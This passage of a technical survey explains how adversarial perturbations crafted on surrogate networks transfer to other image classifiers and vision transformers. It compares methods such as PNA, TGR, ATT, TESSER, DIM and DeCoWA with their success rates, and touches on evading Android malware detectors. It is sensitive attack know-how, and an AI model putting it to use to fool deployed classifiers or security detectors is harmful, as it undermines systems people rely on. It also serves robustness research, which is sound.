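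Little of this depends on attention. Naseer and colleagues also tried MLP-Mixer, which processes patch tokens without attention. It has no class token, so they averaged the patch tokens instead, and success on ResNet-152 rose from 32.7% to 49.8% with the self-ensemble and 55.3% with refinement. On a ResNet-50 surrogate, the unrefined version can't run, because the four stages output 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels and the classifier accepts only 2,048. After they trained layers to convert the sizes, the refined version helped, but much less than on DeiT-S, which has a similar number of parameters. Attacking classifiers at several depths therefore works without a transformer, but a convolutional surrogate requires extra training.

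### Treating attention weights as constants

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, located the problem in the attention step. Let Z be a matrix with one row per token. The network multiplies it by three learned matrices to get queries, keys and values, compares queries with keys to get the attention weights A, and uses those weights to mix the values:

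$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{ZW^Q (ZW^K)^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad Z' = A\,ZW^V$$

where D_h is the length of each query and key. Changing the image changes Z, which affects the output in two ways:

$$dZ' = A\,(dZ)\,W^V + (dA)\,ZW^V$$

The first term is the change in the values at fixed weights, and the second is the change in the weights. The Pay No Attention attack (PNA) drops the second term. Suppose a token's output is 0.7 times its own value plus 0.3 times another token's. The true gradient includes the effect of a perturbation on the 0.7 and the 0.3, whereas PNA treats both as constants. The forward pass still computes fresh weights at every step of the attack.

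Wei and colleagues argue that attention weights are highly specific to the model, so an attack that relies on changing them overfits. They also cite earlier evidence that perturbations transfer worse when their parts depend strongly on one another, and patches interact through attention.

Their first experiment used I-FGSM on ViT-B/16 with 2,000 images. They divided its 12 attention steps into three groups of four and tried all eight combinations of keeping or dropping the weight gradients in each group. Keeping them all gave the lowest success rate on other models, 29.9%, and dropping them all gave the highest, 42.5%. (A later table in the same paper gives 27.0% for the plain attack.)

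PNA removes only the part of the attention gradient that runs through the attention weights. It keeps the gradient through the values, which carries information about how each patch affects the others at the current weights. Its results therefore don't contradict the finding that SGM does worse than the plain attack when it removes the attention gradient from a ViT-B entirely.

An ordinary convolution has no equivalent of PNA because its filter weights don't depend on the image, so the term that PNA deletes is already zero. The idea can be generalized to treating any weights that a network computes from its input as constants. This would apply to the few convolutional designs that compute such weights, but it would change nothing for VGG-16 or a standard ResNet.

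### Random patches and a reward for distance

Wei and colleagues combine PNA with PatchOut, which applies the perturbation to a random subset of patches at each step. With 196 patches, they use 130 at a time. If M is a mask of ones on the chosen patches and zeros elsewhere, the objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; J(f(x + M \odot \delta), y) + \lambda\|\delta\|_2$$

where ⊙ multiplies element by element. They compare the random choice with dropout, the practice of disabling random units during training to prevent overfitting. The second term, with λ = 0.1, rewards perturbations that lie far from the original image.

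Wei and colleagues tested the combined attack from four surrogates: ViT-B/16; PiT-B, which shrinks its grid of tokens in deeper layers; CaiT-S/24, a deeper transformer that adds its class token only in the later layers; and the hybrid Visformer-S. The targets were eight transformers, excluding whichever one was the surrogate, four undefended convolutional networks and three adversarially trained ones. The attack's average success rate was 58.7% on the transformers, compared with 49.1% for MI-FGSM, 42.6% on the undefended convolutional networks, compared with 35.6%, and 22.4% on the adversarially trained ones, compared with 21.5%. The unrefined self-ensemble averaged only 32.2% on the transformers, not far above I-FGSM's 26.2%. Wei and colleagues attribute this low rate to surrogates that have few class tokens or none.

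A separate test with ViT-B/16 as surrogate added the components to I-FGSM one at a time:

| Components | Other transformers | Undefended convolutional | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| PatchOut | 34.9% | 12.6% | 7.1% |
| Distance term | 37.8% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| PNA | 42.5% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| PatchOut and distance term | 48.8% | 24.6% | 14.7% |
| All three | 59.2% | 36.2% | 23.9% |

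PNA is the strongest single component, but PatchOut and the distance term, neither of which relies on the attention mechanism, together account for about two thirds of the gain on transformers. The distance term helps more than PatchOut when used alone, and it would work on any differentiable model.

Those two components may work so well together because the distance term keeps moving the patches that PatchOut skips. Each step moves a pixel by 1.6 levels, and PatchOut skips each patch in about a third of the ten steps, so without the distance term a patch would move by at most 10.6 levels on average and leave much of the budget unused. The loss gives a skipped patch no gradient, but the distance term does, and pushes the patch further in the direction it has already moved. If the attack takes the sign of the gradient, as I-FGSM does, even this weak push produces a full step. Wei and colleagues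 don't test this explanation.

PatchOut is also easy to describe without tokens. An attacker can divide the image into a grid and choose random squares, whatever network processes the image. Matching the grid to the transformer's patches may help but isn't necessary.

### Damping extreme token gradients

PNA treats all attention weights alike. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, instead look for individual tokens with unusually large gradients. They reason that extreme gradients tend to come from features specific to the surrogate and make the attack's direction unstable. Their method, Token Gradient Regularization (TGR), reduces the variance of the gradient inside every block during backpropagation, whereas earlier methods reduced it at the input.

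In each channel (each position in the token vectors), TGR finds the highest and lowest gradients among the tokens and sets both to zero. If five tokens have gradients of 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 4.0 and −3.5 in some channel, TGR zeroes the last two and the variance falls from 5.66 to 0.03. It applies this rule to the layer that computes queries, keys and values (QKV) and to the small network that follows attention (the MLP). Each entry in the map of attention weights concerns a pair of tokens, so there TGR zeroes the whole row and column of each extreme entry. It also multiplies the gradients by 0.25 in the attention map and the MLP, and by 0.75 in the QKV layer.

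Zhang and colleagues used the same four surrogates and 15 targets as Wei and colleagues, with 1,000 images, ten steps, ε = 16/255 and momentum in every method. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, TGR's average success rate on the seven other transformers was 69.8%, compared with 62.8% for PNA and 49.9% for MI-FGSM. The improvement was larger with PiT-B as the surrogate, from 36.7% with MI-FGSM to 63.9% with PNA and 78.7% with TGR. Most of TGR's benefit came from the attention map. On undefended convolutional targets, applying TGR only to that map raised ViT-B/16's success rate from 29.0% to 38.1%, while applying it only to the MLP raised the rate by one percentage point.

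Measurements on ViT-B/16 support the variance explanation, but less strongly than they appear to. The average variance of the gradient inside the network was 38.7 under MI-FGSM, 19.1 under variance tuning (which corrects the gradient using gradients at nearby inputs), and 4.4 under TGR. However, multiplying a set of numbers by 0.25 divides their variance by 16, so TGR's scaling factors would reduce the measured variance even if TGR deleted nothing. The factors also shift weight from the modules to the skip connections, as SGM does, which could improve transfer regardless of the variance.

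Deleting tokens does seem to help. Success rose when Zhang and colleagues deleted one token at each extreme instead of none, and fell once they deleted more than three. But the experiments don't show how much of TGR's gain comes from deletion and how much from a decay like SGM's.

TGR's rule for single tokens has a counterpart in convolutional networks, because each position in a convolutional layer's output also has a vector of channels, but its treatment of attention maps does not. Zhang and colleagues applied TGR to the feature maps of a ResNet-152 surrogate and reached a 67.6% success rate on Inception-ResNet v2, compared with 58.6% for variance tuning and 50.8% for MI-FGSM. On each of two adversarially trained targets, however, variance tuning outperformed TGR by about four points.

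### Scaling instead of deleting

A token with an extreme gradient may matter a great deal to the classification, and deleting its gradient throws that information away. Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer with Adaptive Token Tuning*, therefore reduce such gradients without removing them. In the example above, Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT) would turn the largest gradient, 4.0, into about 2.0. The exact factor depends on how the variance changes from one layer to the next:

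$$g^{(l)} \leftarrow g^{(l)}\left(\gamma + \lambda\left(1 - \sqrt{\Phi^{(l)}/\Phi^{(l+1)}}\right)\right)$$

Here g^(l) is the extreme token gradient in layer l, and Φ^(l) is the variance of the token gradients in that layer. Backpropagation reaches layer l+1 before layer l, so if the variance grows between them, the factor shrinks to compensate.

With the values Ming and colleagues chose, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the compensation is tiny. A fivefold jump in variance between neighbouring layers would change the factor only from 0.5 to 0.488. They report that larger λ smoothed the variance better but did not always improve transfer, which they attribute to lost feature information. The inconsistent improvement counts against the theory that lower variance makes these attacks transfer, and they acknowledge that the link has no theoretical support.

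ATT also contains a partial version of PNA. It sets the gradient through the attention weights to zero in the deeper layers, where attention is thought to be more specific to the model, and only weakens it in the shallower ones. It also weakens the QKV and MLP gradients, by factors that Ming and colleagues tune for each surrogate. Visformer-S, which is shallow, did best when the attention gradient was not set to zero in any layer.

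The third component of ATT replaces PatchOut's random choice of patches with a guided one. It scores each patch by combining the gradients and features of the penultimate layer, as Grad-CAM does to show which parts of an image influence a prediction. ATT is more likely to leave out unimportant patches, and it leaves out more of them as the attack proceeds. In the simplest setting, a patch with an importance of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 has a 92% chance of being included at the first of ten steps and a 20% chance at the last.

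On the same surrogates and targets, ATT without patch selection raised the average success rate of attacks crafted on ViT-B/16 against other transformers to 77.4%, from 69.8% with TGR. The largest gains were on convolutional targets. With CaiT-S/24 as the surrogate, the average success rate on the four undefended convolutional networks rose from 54.0% to 68.2%. Patch selection had a smaller effect. Averaged over the four surrogates, the success rate on those networks was 67.6% without patch selection, 69.5% with random patches and 73.0% with guided ones.

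Cutting off attention in deep layers requires a transformer. The scaling rule needs only a gradient at each position in each layer, and Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, so an attacker could apply both to a ResNet with little change.

### Token norms, blurring and edits to the forward pass

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *TESSER*, keep ATT's cut in the deep attention layers and change how the attack treats individual tokens. ATT and TGR decide which gradients to reduce by looking at the gradients themselves. TESSER looks at the tokens. It takes the length of each token's vector as a sign of how much meaningful content the patch holds, rescales the lengths to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies token i's gradient by

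$$s_i = \gamma_{base} + \lambda(1 - \hat{\alpha}_i)$$

where α̂_i is the rescaled length. The stated aim is to preserve the gradients of important tokens and suppress the rest. With a positive λ, however, the printed formula does the opposite. If γ_base is 0.5 and λ is 0.2, the longest token gets a factor of 0.5 and the shortest gets 0.7. Either λ is negative in practice or the formula contains an error, and the answer affects whether the results support the explanation.

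TESSER's other component slightly blurs the image at each step before the surrogate processes it. At the chosen strength, each pixel keeps about 62% of its own value and takes the rest from its eight neighbours. Backpropagation also passes through the blur, so neighbouring pixels receive more similar gradients. The blur is meant to suppress fine-grained patterns, which Guesmi and Shafique consider more likely to be specific to the surrogate. In their examples, high frequencies made up 53–56% of the perturbation's energy for ATT and 45–47% for TESSER with blurring.

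Blurring requires an image input but not a transformer. Token length also has a close equivalent in convolutional networks, the length of the channel vector at each position of a layer. The scaling of the attention weights has no such equivalent, but it accounts for less than half of the effect. Applying the scaling to all three modules gave an average success rate of 74.4% on undefended convolutional targets, compared with 66.3% when applying it only to the QKV layer and the MLP.

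All the methods from PNA to TESSER act mainly on the backward pass. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that alters the forward pass instead. It varies the attention maps, which according to the paper also makes some gradients vanish. If so, part of its effect may resemble PNA's. The method also keeps a running record of each token's embedding from earlier steps and uses it to steady the current one, much as MI-FGSM does with gradients. This second technique doesn't depend on attention, since an attacker could keep a running record of any layer's output.

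Two other recent methods exploit different properties of transformers. LL2S exploits redundant computation. Other large networks also have redundancy, so the principle could carry over to them, although any step that edits attention could not. dSVA attacks the features of self-supervised transformers, which learn from images without labels. Convolutional networks can also learn this way, so the attack requires a transformer only if transformer features turn out to transfer better.

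### Token methods against a generic one

Zhang et al., Ming et al. and Guesmi et al. used the same surrogates, targets, budget and number of steps, so their results can be compared in one table. Each figure is the average success rate over the four surrogates, excluding attacks on the surrogate itself. None of the methods uses patch selection here.

| Attack | Other transformers | Undefended convolutional | Adversarially trained |
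|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.8% | 36.4% | 21.1% |
| SGM | 59.8% | 38.9% | 19.5% |
| Variance tuning | 61.2% | 47.5% | 31.5% |
| PNA | 65.2% | 49.4% | 29.3% |
| TGR | 74.0% | 56.7% | 33.8% |
| ATT | 80.4% | 67.6% | 43.8% |
| TESSER | 85.0% | 74.4% | 53.6% |

TESSER beats ATT by 4.6 points on transformers and 6.8 on undefended convolutional networks. Guesmi and Shafique claim leads of 7.2 and 10.9, but their transformer average for TESSER includes its 100% success on its own surrogates, while the ATT figures exclude results on surrogates.

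Variance tuning and MI-FGSM are the only methods in the table that don't depend on a particular model component. Variance tuning comes within four points of PNA on transformers and within two on undefended convolutional networks, and it does better than PNA on adversarially trained ones. So dropping the gradient through the attention weights, the most purely transformer-specific operation, has only a small advantage over a generic method. Unlike PNA, though, variance tuning has to compute extra gradients at nearby inputs.

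TGR, ATT and TESSER lead by 13 to 24 points on transformers. Much of what they add to PNA is scaling and smoothing that don't need attention, and TGR's results on a ResNet show that at least some of it works without tokens. Tuning may also explain part of the lead. Ming and colleagues chose how many attention layers to cut off by comparing how well the resulting attacks transferred, and TESSER's settings also vary by surrogate. Variance tuning kept its original settings, and its figures are identical in all three papers, so the later two seem to reuse Zhang and colleagues' results.

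## The case for image transformations

Random resizing and padding improved attacks from the smallest DeiT more than token refinement did, although it uses nothing specific to transformers. It belongs to a large family of attacks that alter the image before the surrogate processes it and compute the gradient through the alteration. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that these attacks often outperform those that change only how the attacker calculates the gradient. Image-altering attacks require almost nothing of the surrogate's architecture, but they do require images that still show the same thing after being altered.

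### One surrogate treated as many

Gu and colleagues write the objective that these methods share as an expected loss over random transformations T of the perturbed image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_T\big[J(f(T(x+\delta)), y)\big]$$

A plain attack is the special case in which T does nothing. Otherwise, the attacker picks a random transformation, applies it to the current adversarial image, and backpropagates through the network and then through T to get the gradient with respect to the untransformed pixels. Some methods use one transformation per step, and others average the gradients over several.

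Suppose five transformed copies of an image all give one pixel a gradient of 0.2, while a second pixel gets 1.0, −0.9, 0.8, −1.1 and 0.1. The averages are 0.2 and −0.02. An attack that uses only the sign still moves both pixels by a full step, but the second pixel's direction is close to arbitrary and will probably reverse when the attacker draws new transformations. Over ten steps, the first pixel reaches the edge of the perturbation budget while the second moves back and forth. The perturbation therefore builds up where the surrogate's response is stable under the transformations. The method assumes that other networks share those stable responses, which averaging does not guarantee.

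*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls this procedure model augmentation. A fixed transformation followed by the surrogate is a classifier, f′(x) = f(T(x)), so an attacker with one network and five transformations can attack five models without further training. But the five models share all their weights, so they differ much less than five separately trained networks would.

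*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument more formally, by comparing transfer to generalisation. Training looks for a model that works on unseen data, while a transfer attack looks for an input that works on unseen models. Since data augmentation improves generalisation, model augmentation should improve transfer. The paper defines the distance between two models as the difference in their average loss. If the surrogate and the target both have an average loss below some small value *a*, the distance between them is also below *a*, so sampling models near the surrogate should cover the target.

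This distance measure is too coarse to support the conclusion by itself, because two classifiers with the same average loss are at distance zero even if they misclassify entirely different images. The evidence that transformed copies of a surrogate resemble real targets has to come from the success rates.

### Translating a photograph and a medical record

The 2019 paper defines a loss-preserving transformation as one that leaves the loss nearly unchanged for every input:

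$$J(f(T(x)), y) \approx J(f(x), y)$$

Moving a photograph of a dog ten pixels to the right satisfies this condition for most image classifiers. The picture still shows a dog, and a convolutional network's filters detect the same patterns slightly further to the right.

Shifting the values in a medical record can change its label, because neighbouring columns measure different quantities. Suppose a record lists age 54, systolic blood pressure 130 and resting heart rate 72. Moving every value one column to the right, with the last value going to the front, gives a 72-year-old with a blood pressure of 54 and a heart rate of 130. The original patient is unremarkable, but the new one would be in shock, so a model would rightly give a different answer. Shifting an image only changes where the camera seems to have pointed, because neighbouring pixels measure the same quantity at neighbouring places.

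The definition needs the word "nearly" because a transformation that kept the surrogate's loss exactly the same for every input would also keep its gradient the same. Averaging over any number of such transformations would give back the plain attack. A useful transformation keeps the true label but still changes the surrogate's loss, and the methods below differ mainly in how they try to do both.

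### Resizing, shifting and dimming

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Diverse Inputs Method (DIM), which randomly resizes and pads images during the attack. At each step, with probability 0.5, the attack enlarges the 299-by-299-pixel image to a random size of up to 329 pixels and places it at random inside a 330-pixel frame of zeros. Xie and others had already used the same operation as a defence, because many adversarial examples stop working after a simple change to the image. Xie and colleagues reasoned that examples optimised under random resizing and padding should be less fragile. The method assumes that an object stays recognisable when it is up to 10% larger and slightly off-centre.

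DIM was tested on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 15/255. Average success rates over the twelve surrogate-target pairs among four undefended networks were 15.6% for I-FGSM, 36.9% for DIM without momentum, 41.4% for MI-FGSM and 65.3% for DIM with momentum. The combined gain is roughly the sum of the separate gains from momentum and resizing. DIM draws only one transformation per step, so momentum may also provide some of the averaging over transformations in the objective.

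Of the harmless changes Xie and colleagues tried, resizing with padding produced the most transferable attacks, ahead of rotation and flipping. The surrogate's training also matters. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that resizing can reduce transfer when the surrogate is a robust model.

The Translation-Invariant Method (TIM) optimises one perturbation for many shifted copies of the image. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, designed it for defended targets, which tend to base their predictions on different regions of the image from ordinary networks. Shifts of up to k pixels in each direction give (2k + 1)² copies, or 49 for k = 3. To avoid computing 49 gradients, they assume that the gradient at a slightly shifted image is almost the same, pixel for pixel, as at the original. The attacker can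 then compute one gradient, shift it 49 ways and average the results, which amounts to blurring it with a kernel W:

$$\nabla_x \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(f(T_{ij}(x)), y) \;\approx\; W * \nabla_x J(f(x), y)$$

Here T_ij shifts the image by i and j pixels, w_ij is the weight of the shifted copy, and ∗ stands for convolution. Larger shifts usually get smaller weights.

Dong, Pang and colleagues justify the shortcut by the translation invariance of convolutional networks. But in an exactly invariant network, the gradient would move with the object, and shifting it back before averaging would recover the original gradient without any blur. TIM's effect is therefore better understood as smoothing the perturbation across neighbouring pixels. The team's best attack fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average. In the 2026 benchmark, TIM raised success against DiffPure, which cleans images before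 classifying them, from MI-FGSM's 13.3% to 32.3%, but lowered it on three of the four transformers.

The Scale-Invariant Method (SIM), from the 2019 paper on model augmentation, makes five copies of an image by dividing every pixel value by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then averages their gradients. A pixel of 200 becomes 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 in the darker copies. SIM assumes that darkening an image doesn't change the object it shows, which holds because zero means black and the ratios between pixels carry most of the content. The same division would change the meaning of a medical record, since halving a normal blood pressure would indicate serious illness. By the chain rule, the gradient reaching the original pixels through the darkest copy is multiplied by 1/16, so the brighter copies usually dominate the average.

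Averaging several copies can matter more than finding a new kind of transformation. In the benchmark, DEM computes several DIM-like copies at each step, each resized by a different amount. Its average success rate across 13 models and defences, including the ResNet-50 surrogate, was 68.1%, compared with 49.6% for DIM and 38.3% for MI-FGSM. Several later and more elaborate transformations scored lower than DEM.

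### Mixing, shuffling and warping

Admix adds a faint copy of an image from another category to the input, for instance a photograph of a dog plus a photograph of a car at a fifth of its brightness. It assumes that pixel values can be added and that the stronger image still determines the label. Unlike resizing or dimming, Admix changes the surrogate's gradient by introducing features of a competing class. Its average in the benchmark was 56.6%, compared with 47.9% for SIM.

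Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, then randomly rearranges and rotates them. Its stated aim is to make different networks attend to similar parts of the image. BSR assumes that recognisable parts are enough to identify an object even when their arrangement is wrong. For example, a person can usually still recognise a dog with its head below its feet. This assumption is much stronger than DIM's, and it would fail for labels that depend on arrangement, such as the digits 6 and 9.

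In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) conclude that convolutional networks rely more on local detail and transformers more on overall shape. When they blurred a growing share of the patches in each image, ResNet-50 lost accuracy quickly, while the transformer DeiT-B largely kept its accuracy. When they filled the whole image with repeats of a single small patch, ResNet-50 did better than DeiT-B. Their transformation therefore distorts local shapes and contours but keeps the overall layout, so that a convolutional surrogate has to rely on features that transformers also use.

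The method, DeCoWA, places nine control points on the image and moves each by a small random amount ξ. A smooth interpolation, the thin-plate spline, works out how far every other pixel should move, as if someone had printed the picture on a rubber sheet and pulled it at nine places. Random pulls can ruin the image, so DeCoWA first adjusts them with one gradient step that lowers the surrogate's loss, and only then computes the gradient for the perturbation:

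$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \min_{\xi} \; J(f(T_\xi(x+\delta)), y)$$

Lin and colleagues describe the inner step as protecting the image's meaning. The step also picks the warps under which the current perturbation is least effective, so the perturbation is optimised on harder cases. Either effect could improve transfer, and the main comparisons do not separate them.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

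Of the image transformations, DeCoWA has the strongest claim to making attacks transfer from one architecture to another. Lin and colleagues generated attacks on two convolutional surrogates, using ten steps, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and momentum for every method. They tested these attacks on eight transformers or hybrids and four convolutional networks. They report the targets' accuracy under attack, but the table gives the percentage of images misclassified, averaged over each group of targets. This includes the 6% to 9% that the targets misclassify without any attack.

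| Method | Inception v3 to transformers | Inception v3 to convolutional | ResNet-50 to transformers | ResNet-50 to convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIM | 29.4% | 49.2% | 38.4% | 64.8% |
| SIM | 37.1% | 61.5% | 52.2% | 78.9% |
| DIM | 38.1% | 65.2% | 51.8% | 79.5% |
| Admix | 46.7% | 74.0% | 63.8% | 88.1% |
| Spectrum simulation | 51.4% | 76.1% | 71.2% | 91.4% |
| DeCoWA | 66.0% | 84.3% | 78.0% | 94.0% |

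Spectrum simulation rescales the image's frequencies at random and adds noise. DeCoWA beats it on transformers by 14.6 points when the attack is crafted on Inception v3 and by 6.8 points when it is crafted on ResNet-50. DeCoWA still does 16 to 18 points worse on transformers than on convolutional networks, but the gap for the other methods is about 20 to 28 points.

The methods in this comparison used different amounts of computation. DeCoWA averaged over 15 warps at each step, and each warp needs one gradient to adjust the pulls and another for the image. It therefore computed 30 gradients per step, compared with 15 for spectrum simulation, five for SIM and one for DIM. Some of DeCoWA's lead over the simpler methods must come from using more samples, as DEM's lead over DIM suggests.

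Lin and colleagues tested transfer in both directions on video, attacking four human-action classifiers, two convolutional and two transformers, on 469 clips. From transformers to convolutional networks, the targets misclassified 52.7% of the clips with DeCoWA, 39.3% with SIM and 8.4% with I-FGSM. From convolutional networks to transformers, the figures were 18.9%, 15.9% and 3.1%. DeCoWA's lead over SIM in that second direction was only three points, compared with more than 25 on photographs. Warping therefore does help attacks transfer between architectures, but how well depends on the data and on which architecture the attack starts from.

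The proposed explanation has weaker support than the success rates. If transfer to transformers required varying local detail while keeping the overall layout, BSR should do badly, because it destroys the layout and leaves the detail inside each block intact apart from a rotation. But in the 2026 benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, BSR averaged 77.1% on the four transformers and DeCoWA 70.5%, with DeCoWA ahead only on ViT. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) notes that most explanations in this family concern image variety or the network's attention, and that there has been less research on how the surrogate's early layers represent the altered copies.

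### Choosing among transformations

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* that the best transformation differs between images and changes during the attack. They ran small trials with five operations (cropping, rotation, shuffling, scaling and mixing), using ResNet-18 to attack nine other models. Shuffling was the best single step for a picture of a dog, but the best two-step sequence was cropping and then scaling, which fooled six of the nine models. Over three steps, a sequence of three different operations did worse than one that used shuffling twice, so adding variety did not always help. The trials covered only a few images, so they illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of how large it is.

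Five operations over ten steps allow 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sequences, which is too many to try in practice. Learning to Transform (L2T) instead keeps a sampling probability for each operation in a pool. At every step it samples several combinations of operations, averages their gradients and updates the image. It then raises the probabilities of the operations that gave a high loss and lowers the others.

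L2T therefore favours transformations under which the perturbation already works well, whereas DeCoWA adjusts its warps towards those under which the perturbation works badly. Their benchmark averages were nevertheless similar, at 76.4% for L2T and 74.4% for DeCoWA. ATTA, which trains a network to find the transformation that best removes the perturbation, follows the same logic as DeCoWA's inner step but scored 40.2%. The selection rule evidently explains little of the difference between methods, and the range of available transformations may explain more.

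Guo, Liu and colleagues drop the selection rule. Their method, Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimization (OPS), samples from a pool that contains common data augmentations, SIM's scaling and DIM's resizing. It also chains up to four of them together, taking equal numbers of single operations, pairs, triples and fours. Before each transformation it adds random noise u to the image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{u,\,T}\big[J(f(T(x+\delta+u)), y)\big]$$

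The noise can be up to three times as large as the perturbation budget. The attacker adds it only to compute the gradient, so it does not appear in the final image.

With its default five noise samples and five operators for each, OPS computes 26 gradients per step. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, it had the highest success rate on six of seven other undefended networks. On ViT it reached 58.7%, compared with 56.1% for DeCoWA and 51.6% for L2T. Using 30 of each raised OPS's rate on ViT to 76.3% but took far more computation. With very few samples, DIM alone did better for the same amount of computation. Guo, Liu and colleagues attribute this to most operators in the pool being less effective than DIM's, so a small sample often misses the best one.

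Guo, Liu and colleagues also applied OPS to three-dimensional point clouds, which are lists of points on an object's surface. They replaced the image operators mainly with rigid movements, such as rotation, because these don't change what the object is. With PointNet as the surrogate and a budget of 0.06, OPS succeeded 56.6% of the time on average against eight other classifiers. The best earlier attack, PF-Attack, averaged 49.0% while moving points by up to 0.16. The OPS objective therefore worked on a new kind of data, but only after they chose new transformations for it.

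On images, extra noise samples and extra operators helped about equally, but on point clouds, extra noise helped more. Guo, Liu and colleagues suggest that rigid movements are too similar for additional ones to add much. Every setting tested included at least one noise sample and one operator, so the results do not show how well noise would work without operators.

### What a transformation must do in any kind of data

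These results point to three conditions, and a transformation can fail any one of them while meeting the other two. It has to keep the true label, and shifting the columns of a medical record does not. It also has to change the surrogate's gradient, because otherwise averaging cancels nothing. An exact symmetry of the network fails this second condition, and rigid movements of a point cloud may partly fail it.

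Finally, the gradient must pass back through the transformation to the original input. Resizing, warping and mixing compute each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones, so backpropagation handles them like another layer. Rounding every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 leaves a photograph recognisable and alters the surrogate's response, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker would get no gradient. Replacing a word with a synonym has no derivative because it is a discrete change.

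The expected-loss objective and the idea of treating f(T(x)) as another model apply wherever someone can find transformations that meet these conditions. The transformations depend on knowledge about images: that position and size rarely affect what an object is, that zero means dark, that a bent picture is still recognizable. Other kinds of data have their own transformations, such as playing a recording more quietly, but someone who understands the data has to supply them. Random noise, the part of OPS closest to a generic method, needs the least such knowledge, because it requires only that a small numerical change to the input doesn't change the label.

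## The case for general principles: what theory says makes an attack transfer

Every attack described so far changes the surrogate's gradient. Whether the change helps also depends on the target's gradient, and a short calculation relates the two without reference to any component of either network. Several groups have built theories of transfer on this calculation or on related ideas. These theories are useful to an attacker only if they are precise enough to guide the design of an attack.

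### The first-order account

Let g_s and g_t be the loss gradients of the surrogate and the target at the clean input. FGSM on the surrogate adds ε · sign(g_s) to the input. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it changes by

$$\Delta J_t \approx \epsilon\; g_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s)$$

Suppose an input has four values, the target's gradient is (3, −1, 2, −1) and the surrogate's is (1, −2, −1, −3). Following the surrogate's signs, the attacker raises the first value by ε and lowers the other three by ε. The target's loss rises by 3ε from the first value and by ε each from the second and fourth, but falls by 2ε from the third, where the signs differ, for a total gain of 3ε. An attacker with access to the target's gradient would match all four signs and gain 7ε.

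Each mismatched sign reduces the attack's gain by 2ε times the size of the target's gradient at that value, so one mismatch on a gradient of 2 reduces the gain from 7ε to 3ε. The size of the surrogate's gradient doesn't affect the gain. The surrogate is most sensitive to the fourth value, but the attack gains only ε there.

With a large perturbation budget, an attack can transfer even if the surrogate's gradient agrees only slightly with the target's. Suppose the target's gradient has the same size at every pixel and the surrogate matches its sign at 55% of them. The attack then raises the target's loss by 55% − 45% = 10% as much as a direct attack would. With a budget of 16 levels, that equals a direct attack of 1.6 levels, and the panda example needed only about one. The calculation is rough because real losses curve over 16 levels, but it shows how two networks with quite different gradients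 can misclassify the same adversarial examples.

### Alignment, gradient size and complexity

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this account into quantities that one can measure. They limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each value. The best perturbation for the surrogate then points along g_s, and the target's loss rises by

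$$\Delta J_t \approx \epsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\,R, \qquad R = \frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|_2\,\|g_t\|_2}$$

R, the gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In the four-value example it is 6/15 = 0.4, so a transferred attack gets 40% of the direct gain.

The length of g_t depends on the target, so the attacker cannot change it. A target with a steep loss is vulnerable to attacks from every surrogate. The attacker can influence only R and a third quantity, the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at the adversarial example would vary if the surrogate were retrained on another sample of the same data. If it varies a lot, the maximum that the attack found may be specific to one training set. This variability makes the overfitting explanation of iterated attacks measurable.

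Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained a complex version and a simpler, more strongly regularised version of support vector machines (linear and non-linear), logistic regression, ridge classifiers and small neural networks. They trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. The simpler versions had smaller gradients and resisted direct attacks better. They were also better surrogates on average, even with a fifth of the training data. Alignment correlated significantly with the ratio of the target's error under a transferred attack to its error under a direct one.

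Demontis and colleagues ran their second test on Android apps. The data contain about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious apps, each described by yes-or-no features such as whether the app requests a certain permission. They kept the 5,000 most informative features and let the attacker add up to 30 of them to a malicious app, but not remove any, because that might break the malware.

This budget limits the number of changes, so the attacker has to choose which values to change, and the size of the surrogate's gradient does matter. If the attacker in the earlier example could change only one value by one unit, they would choose the fourth, where the surrogate's gradient is −3, and raise the target's loss by 1. A direct attacker would choose the first value and raise the loss by 3.

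Simpler surrogates transferred better here too, for all five kinds of model. The p-values were at most 0.02, which in a test based on ten repetitions means that the simpler surrogate transferred better in at least nine. The tests do not measure the size of the effect.

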